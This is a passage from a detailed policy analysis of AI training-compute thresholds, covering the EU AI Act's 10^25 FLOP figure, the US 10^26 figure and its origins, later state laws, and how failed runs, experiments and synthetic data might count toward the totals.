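### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act. The Commission adopts such an act itself, within limits set by the law, and the act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This is much quicker than amending the Act. The Commission could also add further thresholds, according to *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier version of its questions and answers.

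Lawyers and officials describe this power differently. The leaked draft "empowered" the Commission to amend the threshold. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* says the final Act imposes a statutory duty to update it when necessary, whereas the Commission's questions and answers say that it "may" do so. Even a duty to update the threshold "when necessary" would leave the Commission a lot of discretion.

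The draft gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the leading developers, because each operation becomes cheaper and more developers can afford 10^25 operations.

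The 10^25 threshold serves a definition based on "the most advanced models", a standard that rises whenever somebody releases a better model. The threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so it was bound to fit the definition less well as developers increased their compute. The negotiators evidently expected this, since they allowed for changes to the threshold in the same article.

### What goes into the total

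Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training but does not define the word. Under recital 111, in the law's preamble, the total includes computation used in all activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but recitals create no duties by themselves.

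The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a general rule that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts, with specific rules for individual items such as discarded runs. The rule is close to recital 111, but the two tests can give different results. If a developer starts a training run to improve a model, then abandons it and uses none of the result, the run was intended to enhance the model's capabilities, as the recital requires, but it is debatable whether it contributed to them. Erben and colleagues recommended a third wording, under which everything that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model would count unless a rule excludes it.

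The general rule for what to count came 19 months after the 10^25 threshold. This matters if negotiators had the GPT-4 estimate in mind, because that estimate, based on chips and training time, is closer to a count of a single training run than to the broad total the guidelines now require. Each item the Commission adds to the count makes the threshold stricter in practice, although the number in the law stays the same.

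The Act has an odd definition of a floating-point operation, which covers any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value, and chips do this constantly during training. The simple formula, which the Commission accepts, leaves assignments out, so the literal definition has had no visible effect so far.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission also says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so its counting rule is the one that matters in practice until a court rules on the question. A provider may count differently if it thinks the Act allows it, but it must then expect to defend its method to the Commission and possibly in court.

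### Higher, lower or something else

Critics disputed the number from the start. Hacker thought 10^25 too high, and The Future Society recommended stricter binding duties from 10^24. It estimated that even the Parliament's demanding version of the rules would cost a developer only 1.34% of its total investment in a model at 10^24, and 0.42% at 10^25. The estimate relies on assumptions about salaries and testing time, but it allows for five extra full-time staff for three months, and the share would still be small if the true cost were two or three times higher.

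Erben and colleagues took the opposite view in 2025 and advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Epoch AI had already listed 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. Erben and colleagues also suggest linking the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, so this rule would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25, half the fixed number they recommend. The study is advice from outside experts and does not represent the Commission's position.

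The case for a lower threshold starts from efficiency. If developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it used to catch, and a higher one will miss more. At the end of 2023, Kutterer already expected any compute threshold to "decay over time" for this reason. Erben and colleagues also list efficiency as a reason to lower the threshold, but they give more weight to the regulator's capacity and to society's ability to adapt. People may find defences against a model's misuse, sometimes with the help of other models, which would make a capability that was risky in 2023 less risky later.

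Much of this disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. A regulator that wants to learn what the newest models can do should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. A regulator that wants to oversee every model that could, say, help someone build a weapon should lower it as training becomes more efficient, so that it keeps covering the same level of capability. The Act's definition favours the first purpose, since it compares each model with the most advanced ones. But a dangerous capability remains dangerous when a better model comes out, and supporters of a lower threshold can fairly ask why the duties should lapse.

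DeepSeek made the question urgent in January 2025. The company had built models close to the frontier, by its own account at a fraction of the usual cost. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. That spring a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Pinsent Masons that the Commission was watching both the large number of models probably above the threshold and DeepSeek's demonstration that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

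No single threshold solves both problems, because raising it would exempt some of the many models above it but leave even more room below it for efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Regnier said that the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with direct measures of capability, and that it could designate individual models in the meantime. Pinsent Masons thought DeepSeek a very likely candidate for designation. The firm also noted that the Commission's president had promised to cut red tape and that the US government was attacking EU technology rules, so raising the threshold would have been more politically welcome than lowering it.

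Raising the threshold and relying on designation for efficient models is a reasonable combination, and Erben and colleagues mention designation as a safety net. But the Commission bears the burden of proof below the threshold, so this would add work for its small staff, whose limited capacity is the main argument for raising the threshold.

Others doubt that compute should have such a prominent role. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as developers make more use of distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models. They recommend that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these rules, reconsider the role of the thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in the outcome, supported the project, though the authors state that the views are their own.

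### The position in late 2026

The Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold by April 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months. The governments' change of role is striking because three of the largest had resisted binding rules in 2023, but the report's opening does not name the governments or give the threshold they wanted.

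On 29 May 2026, the Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act but apparently left the threshold unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, describes the amendments as a response to practical problems such as missing technical standards and unfinished national supervision. They are best known for postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The public record shows no delegated act on the compute threshold either, so 10^25 appears to remain in force three years after negotiators agreed on it.

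The 10^25 threshold has had more serious consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Before then, a provider that disputed its place in the upper tier risked little by waiting.

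For older models, the right to contest could partly make up for an outdated threshold. A provider whose model was at the frontier in 2024 can argue that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones, and this argument becomes stronger with every new release. But the Act reserves such arguments for exceptional cases, and the provider has to make them one model at a time. If dozens of providers did so, the Commission's staff would be busy with the models that concern it least. A delegated act would deal with all of them at once.

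## How the United States arrived at 10^26

The number 10^26 entered United States policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It had appeared that July as an example in a paper written partly by AI company staff. The order's wording suggests that its drafters knew the paper well, but none of them is known to have explained the number.

### The July 2023 paper

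In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that governments should oversee "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could endanger public safety. Eight of the 24 listed authors gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere. According to a note on the first page, being listed did not commit an author or an employer to every claim.

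The number appears twice in an appendix on how a law might define such models. It is first suggested as a trigger, with a regulator treating any general model trained with more than, "for example", 10^26 FLOP as potentially dangerous. It then appears as an exemption, to assure small and academic developers that no rule applied to them. The paper says explicitly that it makes no definite recommendation, so it would be wrong to say that it proposed 10^26.

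The authors also didn't derive the 10^26 threshold from any danger. The appendix shows that models trained with more compute tend to have broader abilities, which supports using compute but doesn't explain why the line is at 10^26. The only calculation given for the number is in a footnote, which estimates that a run of this size would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. The authors saw the high cost as an advantage, because a developer who can afford such a run can also afford to comply with a regulation.

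The choice makes more sense given two other statements in the paper. It says that no general model yet had sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that the next generation might. It also says that some of its authors wanted to define frontier development as training with more compute than any model already in use. A threshold just above the existing models would suit both views, and 10^26 was the next power of ten.

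Anderljung and colleagues expected a fixed threshold to become outdated as algorithms improved. They suggested that it could fall by a formula tied to benchmark results, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. They also worried that someone could download a model just below the threshold and train it further until it crossed, so they suggested light requirements for open models at a threshold 10 or 100 times lower.

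### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, as reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI laws, told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from developers of powerful models and owners of large computing clusters. Until the Secretary defined the technical conditions, the duty applied to:

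- any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations";
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 such operations;
- any cluster of machines in one data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

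All three numbers were provisional. The Secretary was supposed to replace them after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then to update the conditions regularly. The order also used 10^26 as a provisional threshold for reports that US cloud companies would have to make about foreign customers.

The order's threshold for reporting a cluster is a peak of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model. The order therefore covered any facility that could train a reportable model in about a month. The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, presumably because such models are much smaller and could help someone design a pathogen, but the order gives no reason for 10^23 either.

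Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's parameters and how the parameters were protected, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. They needed no licence and faced no limit on how much they could train.

The order gives little detail on how to count training compute. It covers both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by training with integer arithmetic, as a literal reading of the EU threshold might allow. Otherwise, it refers only to the computing power used to train a model, and section 4.2 does not specify whether this includes generating synthetic data or abandoned runs.

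### The trail from paper to order

The order's definition of a dangerous model strongly resembles the paper's. Anderljung and colleagues listed four examples of dangerous capabilities, and three of them appear in the order: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control. The last is nearly word for word. The paper has "through means of deception and obfuscation" and the order has "through means of deception or obfuscation". Whoever wrote this part of the order had either read the paper or worked from a text they shared.

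This makes it likely that the number came from the paper too, although anyone who knew the public estimate for GPT-4 and wanted the next power of ten above it would also have arrived at 10^26.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2026), an interview recorded in late 2025, Biden's special adviser on AI traces his belief in the importance of compute to research on "scaling laws", which by 2020 had tied AI performance to computing power. The team behind the best-known paper on the subject later founded Anthropic. Buchanan and a few colleagues brought this view to the White House in 2021 and applied it first to chip exports to China. He admits that he would have liked another try at some of the technical parameters in the chip rules. This history explains why the order measured compute, but not why it set the threshold at 10^26.

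Some critics point to RAND, a research institute that advises the government. A September 2024 letter to RAND's head, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), accuses it of an "outsized role" in drafting the order, especially Section 4, which contains the thresholds. The letter also says that a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is hostile to the order, and even if its account is right, RAND's involvement in Section 4 would not show who chose 10^26.

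Companies may also have had some influence. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, various AI labs and scholars had supported a compute threshold. But a lab could support a threshold without seeking one that its own models didn't reach, and there is no public evidence that any company lobbied for 10^26.

### Why the two thresholds are ten times apart

No known model was above 10^26 when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the threshold. That estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter alone, but The Future Society also counted no models above 10^26 at the end of 2023. Even in September 2024, the Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually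 all models in use". It cited an Epoch AI article, although it had sent developers a compulsory survey in January. The survey answers were confidential, which may be why it cited a public source.

GPT-4 therefore falls between the American and European thresholds. A drafter looking for a power of ten near 2 × 10^25 can choose 10^25, which covers GPT-4, or 10^26, which does not. Commission officials said they wanted to capture the frontier models of the day. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) reports that the drafters of the American rules wanted to separate the best existing systems from a next generation that could be more powerful. Once each side had decided whether to cover existing models, the habit of using round numbers led to thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

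Later researchers describe the two thresholds in the same way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes 10^26 as above the frontier, where new capabilities are hard to predict, and 10^25 as at the frontier, where models may already be dangerous. This reading is sensible, but it is not evidence of what the drafters intended.

Someone drafting the EU text had almost certainly read the American executive order, so the EU is unlikely to have overlooked the American figure. The AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation contains the odd phrase "or assignment", which also appears in the order, and the order predates the December deal.

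Politics is a plausible explanation for why the United States set a higher threshold than the EU, though no document confirms it. Buchanan said in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), a public interview at a Washington think tank, that the administration had tried to take "a light touch on AI". The two developers that The Future Society listed above 10^25, OpenAI and Inflection, were both American, so a US threshold of 10^25 would have put duties on domestic companies from the first day, whereas the EU's put them on foreign ones. The weight of the duties can't explain the gap. Reporting takes little work, so the United States could have required it for many models, while the EU's testing and security duties are a reason to cover few.

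The tenfold gap between the two thresholds also represents only about 17 months of growth, or roughly one generation of models, because training compute for frontier language models was growing about fivefold a year. The actual gap in operations is probably a little wider than tenfold, because the EU's cumulative total explicitly includes work, such as generating synthetic data, that the order does not mention.

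### What each threshold costs

In March 2024 Jack Clark converted both thresholds into money. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which trains models of this size, so he had an interest in where the thresholds lay, but he published every step. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed NVIDIA's H100 chip, 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and a bulk rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

- 2,000 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 per second.
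- 8 × 10^14 × 3,600 seconds = 2.88 × 10^18 per chip-hour.
- 10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) = 34.7 million chip-hours.
- 34.7 million × $2 = $69.4 million.

The estimate for 10^25 is a tenth of that, $6.9 million. Clark multiplied both figures by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware trouble, which gives about $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25.

The estimated cost of 10^26 operations depends heavily on the assumptions. For the older A100 chip, using 16-bit arithmetic at 60% utilisation and 80 cents an hour, Clark estimated $119 million before any allowance for trouble. At the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1 405B, using H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^26 operations take 68.5 million chip-hours. That costs $137 million at Clark's price of $2 an hour, or $205 million with his allowance. The cost is also proportional to the rental price, so Clark's $104 million estimate becomes $52 million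 at $1 an hour and $208 million at $4. "About $100 million" was a fair summary for early 2024, give or take a factor of two, but it will not stay accurate as chips change.

These sums cover only the computing for one model, without salaries or most experiments.

Clark predicted from this difference that the EU would have to regulate far more models than it expected. Very few companies had probably spent $100 million on a single run, he reasoned, but many had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, France's Mistral. A developer might welcome that argument, but later evidence supports it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were above 10^25.

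### What became of the number

The stopgap outlived the order. Federal agencies and state legislators reused 10^26 several times, with different wording about what counts.

| Measure | Threshold | Operations that count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10^26 | "integer or floating-point operations" used to train the model | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, and a cost of at least $100 million | Operations used in training | Vetoed |
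| Commerce reporting rule (September 2024) | More than 10^26 | "computational operations" in a "training run" | Apparently never final |
| Commerce export rule (January 2025) | 10^26 or more | "operations" in pre-training and later training | Abandoned before the licence duty applied |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Integer and floating-point operations in the original run and in the developer's later training | Signed September 2025 |
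| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | More than 10^26 | Close to SB 53 since its amendment | Signed December 2025 |
| Trump's order (June 2026) | A classified test of cyber skills | None | Voluntary framework |

The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule was the most careful federal attempt to define training compute. It defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Companies would have had to report every quarter on any training run above the threshold that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds for models and clusters.

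The proposal also applied the threshold to the training run rather than the model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Under the executive order, it has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and must report. Under the proposed rule, it could argue that these were two runs, each below the threshold. The rule's definition treats "training" and "training run" as the same thing, so it doesn't settle whether this is one run or two. However, a run above 10^26 would have been reportable even if the developer discarded the result.

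For clusters, the Department kept the figure of 10^20 operations per second but specified that it meant performance "without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut in which a chip skips zeros. It doubles the speed on the data sheet but, as Clark notes, generally has no bearing on training. In 8-bit arithmetic, the cluster threshold equals about 50,000 H100 chips without sparsity and 25,000 with it. In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, it equals about 101,000. In its proposal, the Department did not say which number format to use.

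AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts that Donald Trump then revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. This also revoked the instruction behind the rule.

A week before that, the Commerce Department had issued a rule with the first American export controls on AI models. It required a licence to send abroad the parameters of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, "operations" included those used in pre-training and in subsequent training. The threshold could also rise automatically, because the rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced model whose parameters anyone could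 download. Controlling the weaker model would have achieved little when a stronger one was freely available. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer have needed a licence. This threshold could only rise, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had suggested one that falls as algorithms improve.

The rule was never tested in practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Department announced it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce the requirements due on 15 May 2025, and promised a replacement.

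California had meanwhile tried to attach real safety duties to the number. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models above 10^26 that also cost at least $100 million. Wiener wrote, in a passage that KSL quotes, that the high threshold would exclude many models known to "lack the ability to cause critical harm". This is the clearest defence of 10^26 by someone who wrote it into a bill, although it concerns the state's bill and not the federal order. (The article describes 10^26 as operations per second, a common mistake. A machine that fast would be a million times more powerful than the order's cluster threshold.)

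Under the bill's cost test, whether a model was covered could have depended on whether its developer had to include the cost of failures. On Clark's figures, a run of 10^26 operations cost $69 million if nothing went wrong, so the bill would have covered runs without failures only from about 1.4 × 10^26. With his allowance for failures, the 10^26 run cost $104 million and would have been covered. Cheaper chips would have raised the effective compute threshold every year, even though better algorithms were a reason to lower it.

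Critics objected to the number for different reasons. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm and had co-written the July 2023 paper with 23 others, wrote a year later that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought the measure had been created in good faith but was already becoming obsolete, because developers were doing more with smaller models. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute supported the bill, accepted that the thresholds were imperfect but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it selected models by their size and cost.

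A year later he signed SB 53, which has lighter duties, mostly about transparency. It keeps 10^26 but drops the $100 million cost test, and its stricter duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, a point the executive order left open. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act with both 10^26 and a $100 million cost test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would amend it to bring it closer to California's law, which they did.

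The federal government has since tried a threshold based on capabilities. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The framework for developers is voluntary, as DLA Piper (2026) explains, and two officials pushed for language ruling out compulsory licences. Such a test is a more direct measure than compute of what worries the government. Before training, however, a developer can work out whether a run will pass 10^26 but not how the model will do on a secret test.

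## Failed runs, experiments and discarded versions

Most of the compute that large developers use for research goes into tests, failed runs and models that nobody outside the company uses, and it contributes nothing directly to a released model's parameters. Whether it should count toward a threshold depends on what it did for the released model, so the answer differs by type of work.

### What developers throw away

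Before a large run, developers test their choices on small models or short runs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Its rule was never to change anything without a test showing that the change helps. A change that worked became part of the baseline for the next test. Intuition is a poor guide to what will help. For example, training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they look like excellent training text. Such experiments shape the released model, sometimes decisively, by informing decisions about it, but none of their parameters end up in it.

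Developers save copies of the parameters at intervals, so when a large run crashes they can reload the latest copy and repeat only the steps after it. The training up to that copy still contributes to the released model. For Llama 3.1 405B, lost time of all kinds came to less than 10%. SmolLM3 had a more serious failure, and Hugging Face restarted the run after 1 trillion tokens. If the second attempt began with fresh parameters, none of the first attempt's compute contributed to the released model. By the simple formula, the first attempt had used 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 2.0 × 10^23 for the full 11 trillion tokens.

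Developers also finish some models that they never release. Such a model affects later ones only through what the staff learn from it, unless developers use it to generate training data or to teach another model.

Finally, a developer can train several versions side by side and release the best. The released model contains none of the discarded versions' parameters, but the developer could not have selected it without training them for comparison.

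### The published rules

The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions and branches because their information is "not explicitly included in the final model". If several retained variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best of them in each period of, say, six months.

Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches, but for a different reason. They think experiments advance the field in general, much as earlier research does, rather than adding directly to one model's capabilities, so they count only the final training run.

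Under the European Commission's guidelines, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities counts, but developers may leave out computation that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data. It doesn't mention failed pre-training runs or discarded versions. The guidelines are clearer about a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. For that threshold, only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates counts, so discarded versions are excluded.

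Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a developer spends on the way to the finished system, including data preparation and testing. They exempt free public resources and work done purely to reduce risks to society. They argue mainly that a narrow count encourages developers to move work outside it. They are no more neutral than the developers' Forum, because two of the three have fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, which supported California's SB 1047.

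| Does it count? | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | No | No | Not if only people learn from them | Yes |
| Crashed run, up to the saved copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steps after the saved copy | No, by its reasoning | No, by their reasoning | Unclear | Yes |
| Finished model, never released | No | No | Not if only people learn from it | Yes, if part of the same project |
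| Losing versions | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Versions merged into one model | Yes, if further training integrates them | Yes, with any shared part counted once | Yes | Yes |

The American measures don't mention failed or exploratory work, though the Commerce Department's unfinished reporting rule would have covered a large enough run even if the developer discarded it.

### One project, several totals

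Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on versions it abandons, then trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Forum's rule, the training compute is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold of 10^25. Under Casper and colleagues' rule, it is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice that threshold. Both totals are well below the American threshold of 10^26.

Erben and colleagues' definition also gives 9 × 10^24, but their proposal to average this with a hardware estimate could give a higher figure. If the developer used the chip-hours for the whole project, the geometric mean of the two estimates would be √(0.9 × 2.4) × 10^25, or about 1.5 × 10^25. The model would then be over the threshold because of work that the definition excludes. To avoid this, the developer would have to subtract the abandoned versions' chip-hours before averaging, which requires records of where each job ran.

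Under the Commission's guidelines, the total depends on how the developer used the abandoned versions. If the staff studied them and then started afresh, the total is 9 × 10^24. If the final run started from the parameters of an abandoned version, the computation used to produce those parameters counts too. If that computation was 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25. If the abandoned versions were rival candidates for release, the guidelines don't directly cover the case, so a developer could argue for 9 × 10^24 and a regulator for 2.4 × 10^25.

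### Choosing the best of ten

In its rule on synthetic data, the Commission has already accepted the main argument for counting rival versions of a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The same reasoning applies to a developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the best, since it needed all ten to find that one.

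There is a reasonable case for treating failed experiments differently. When an experiment fails and the developer discards the results, only knowledge remains, and that knowledge may help every later model the firm builds. It would be hard to say which model's count should include the experiment's compute. But this argument doesn't apply to the ten versions, because the developer trained them all for the same purpose and kept one.

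Erben and colleagues count a computation if it updates the released model's parameters. This test is easier to apply, but it treats similar cases differently. A developer that trains ten versions of a model counts all ten if it averages their parameters, but only one if it picks the best. Erben and colleagues concede that merging adds less capability than the extra computation would suggest, but they still count that computation, so a small gain in capability can't be the reason for excluding the losing versions.

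Their general-knowledge argument is strongest for discoveries such as a better training algorithm, which the firm will use for years and others may copy. It is weaker for tuning one model's mix of training data, because competitors never see the results and the firm may not be able to reuse them for its next model.

Counting all ten runs in full would still exaggerate their effect. Runs that differ only in their random starting parameters will probably end up much alike, so the best will be little better than the average. Trying different data or designs can produce a real gain, though normally a smaller one than a single run with ten times the compute. Gaming is also a less serious worry here than for other exclusions, because a developer that reports honestly can benefit from this one only by discarding parameters it has trained. Casper and colleagues' most concrete example of a misleadingly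 low figure, DeepSeek-V3, involves distillation, where the results of the uncounted work do pass into the new model.

The Commission's exception is also hard to apply when AI agents run the experiments, because it refers to humans. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that run training experiments and use the results to develop better recipes. If an agent uses a failed trial to plan the next one, no human has learnt anything, so on a literal reading the trial counts, even though it would be exempt if an engineer had run it. A developer might argue that the exception still applies because a person approved the final recipe, and the guidelines don't settle whether that is enough.

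### How much computing is at stake

The best-known estimate, by Epoch AI, is that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research. Press reports put the research cost at $1 billion a year, spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes, and Epoch AI assumed two years. The final runs' share would be about 12% with one year and about 8% with three, so the assumption makes little difference.

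The cost of the final runs is less certain. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips, training time and rental price put the cost of that model alone between $130 million and $1.2 billion, though the extremes are unlikely. Even $1.2 billion would be only 24% of the total. The spending figures also include projections for the last quarter of 2024.

Open developers have since published more detailed figures, though for much smaller models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, 2026) reports that development, including experiments and failed runs, took 82.2% of the compute for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Earlier work on projects that consisted mostly of pre-training had put the share at about 50%. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), a study of the earlier OLMo models, was by its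 own account the first to report the environmental impact of development for large language models.

| Project | Unit | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Spending | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Spending | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | Compute | About 18% |
| Moshi | Chip-hours | Under 4% |
| SmolLM3 | Chip-hours | Under 67% |

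*What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog post, reports that experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 took more than 160,000 chip-hours, over half as much as the final run. The three company figures, from Epoch AI and from Denain and Wu, measure spending, not operations. If OpenAI's other work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of its operations instead of 9.6%.

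*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model from the laboratory Kyutai. Design and tuning took 71% of the compute. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, where "failed" means the result was too poor even to help choose settings. Another 11% went on safety analyses and on experiments to justify design choices in the published paper. A dispute about "failed runs" is therefore mostly about design and tuning, which did shape the model.

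The shares vary too much for a regulator to estimate a project's total compute by multiplying the final run's compute by a standard factor. They vary even within one project. Moshi's fairly conventional language model took about 6.5 times as much compute in total as its final training, while the novel speech model built on top of it took about 40 times as much as its own final training.

No comparable breakdown exists for a frontier developer in 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so its 2024 proportions may no longer hold.

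### Charging research to a model

Counting the compute for a whole project requires deciding where one project ends and the next begins. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that research within a company is never completely isolated and that some ambiguity is inevitable. This ambiguity can be large enough to affect whether a model is covered.

Suppose a firm uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on shared research and releases two models, with final runs of 6 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24. If it counts all the research toward each model, the totals are 1.8 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, both above the EU threshold. If it divides the research in proportion to the final runs, the totals are 1.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^24, and only the larger model is above the threshold. If it also releases four small models and divides the research equally among all six, the totals for the original two fall to 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24, and neither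 is covered, although the firm has used more compute overall.

A rule would also need a starting date, because each model builds on research from earlier years. Without one, each new model's count would include all of the firm's past research compute, and eventually every release would exceed the threshold. Even a project that tries to include its failures has to choose where its count starts. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* includes failed trials in its AI agents' trial counts but leaves out preliminary work such as preparing benchmarks.

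Failed runs may go unrecorded unless someone requires records of them. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) compares AI-run experiments with and without enforced record-keeping. Without it, 43 of 50 trials left no entry in the log, and all 43 had failed. This shows that the missing records are those of failed runs, but not how many go missing in practice, because the two test cases were chosen to cover different failure rates.

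Missing records are also a problem for the narrow rules, because a regulator needs the developer's logs to check that an excluded run was an experiment, or that nothing from an abandoned version was kept. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that state each activity's purpose, its compute and the reason for any exemption. A regulator could require these reports and still apply the threshold to a narrower total. The reports would then show how much compute each exclusion removes. They need not list every small test, since at Kyutai 13% of the runs accounted for nearly 89% of the compute.

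## Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Synthetic data and reinforcement learning both involve a lot of computation that doesn't update a model's parameters. A developer runs a model many times to produce text, selects or scores the results, and trains on them. A rule that counts only the training leaves out the computation used to produce the text, which can take more operations than the training itself.

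### How running a model can cost more than training it

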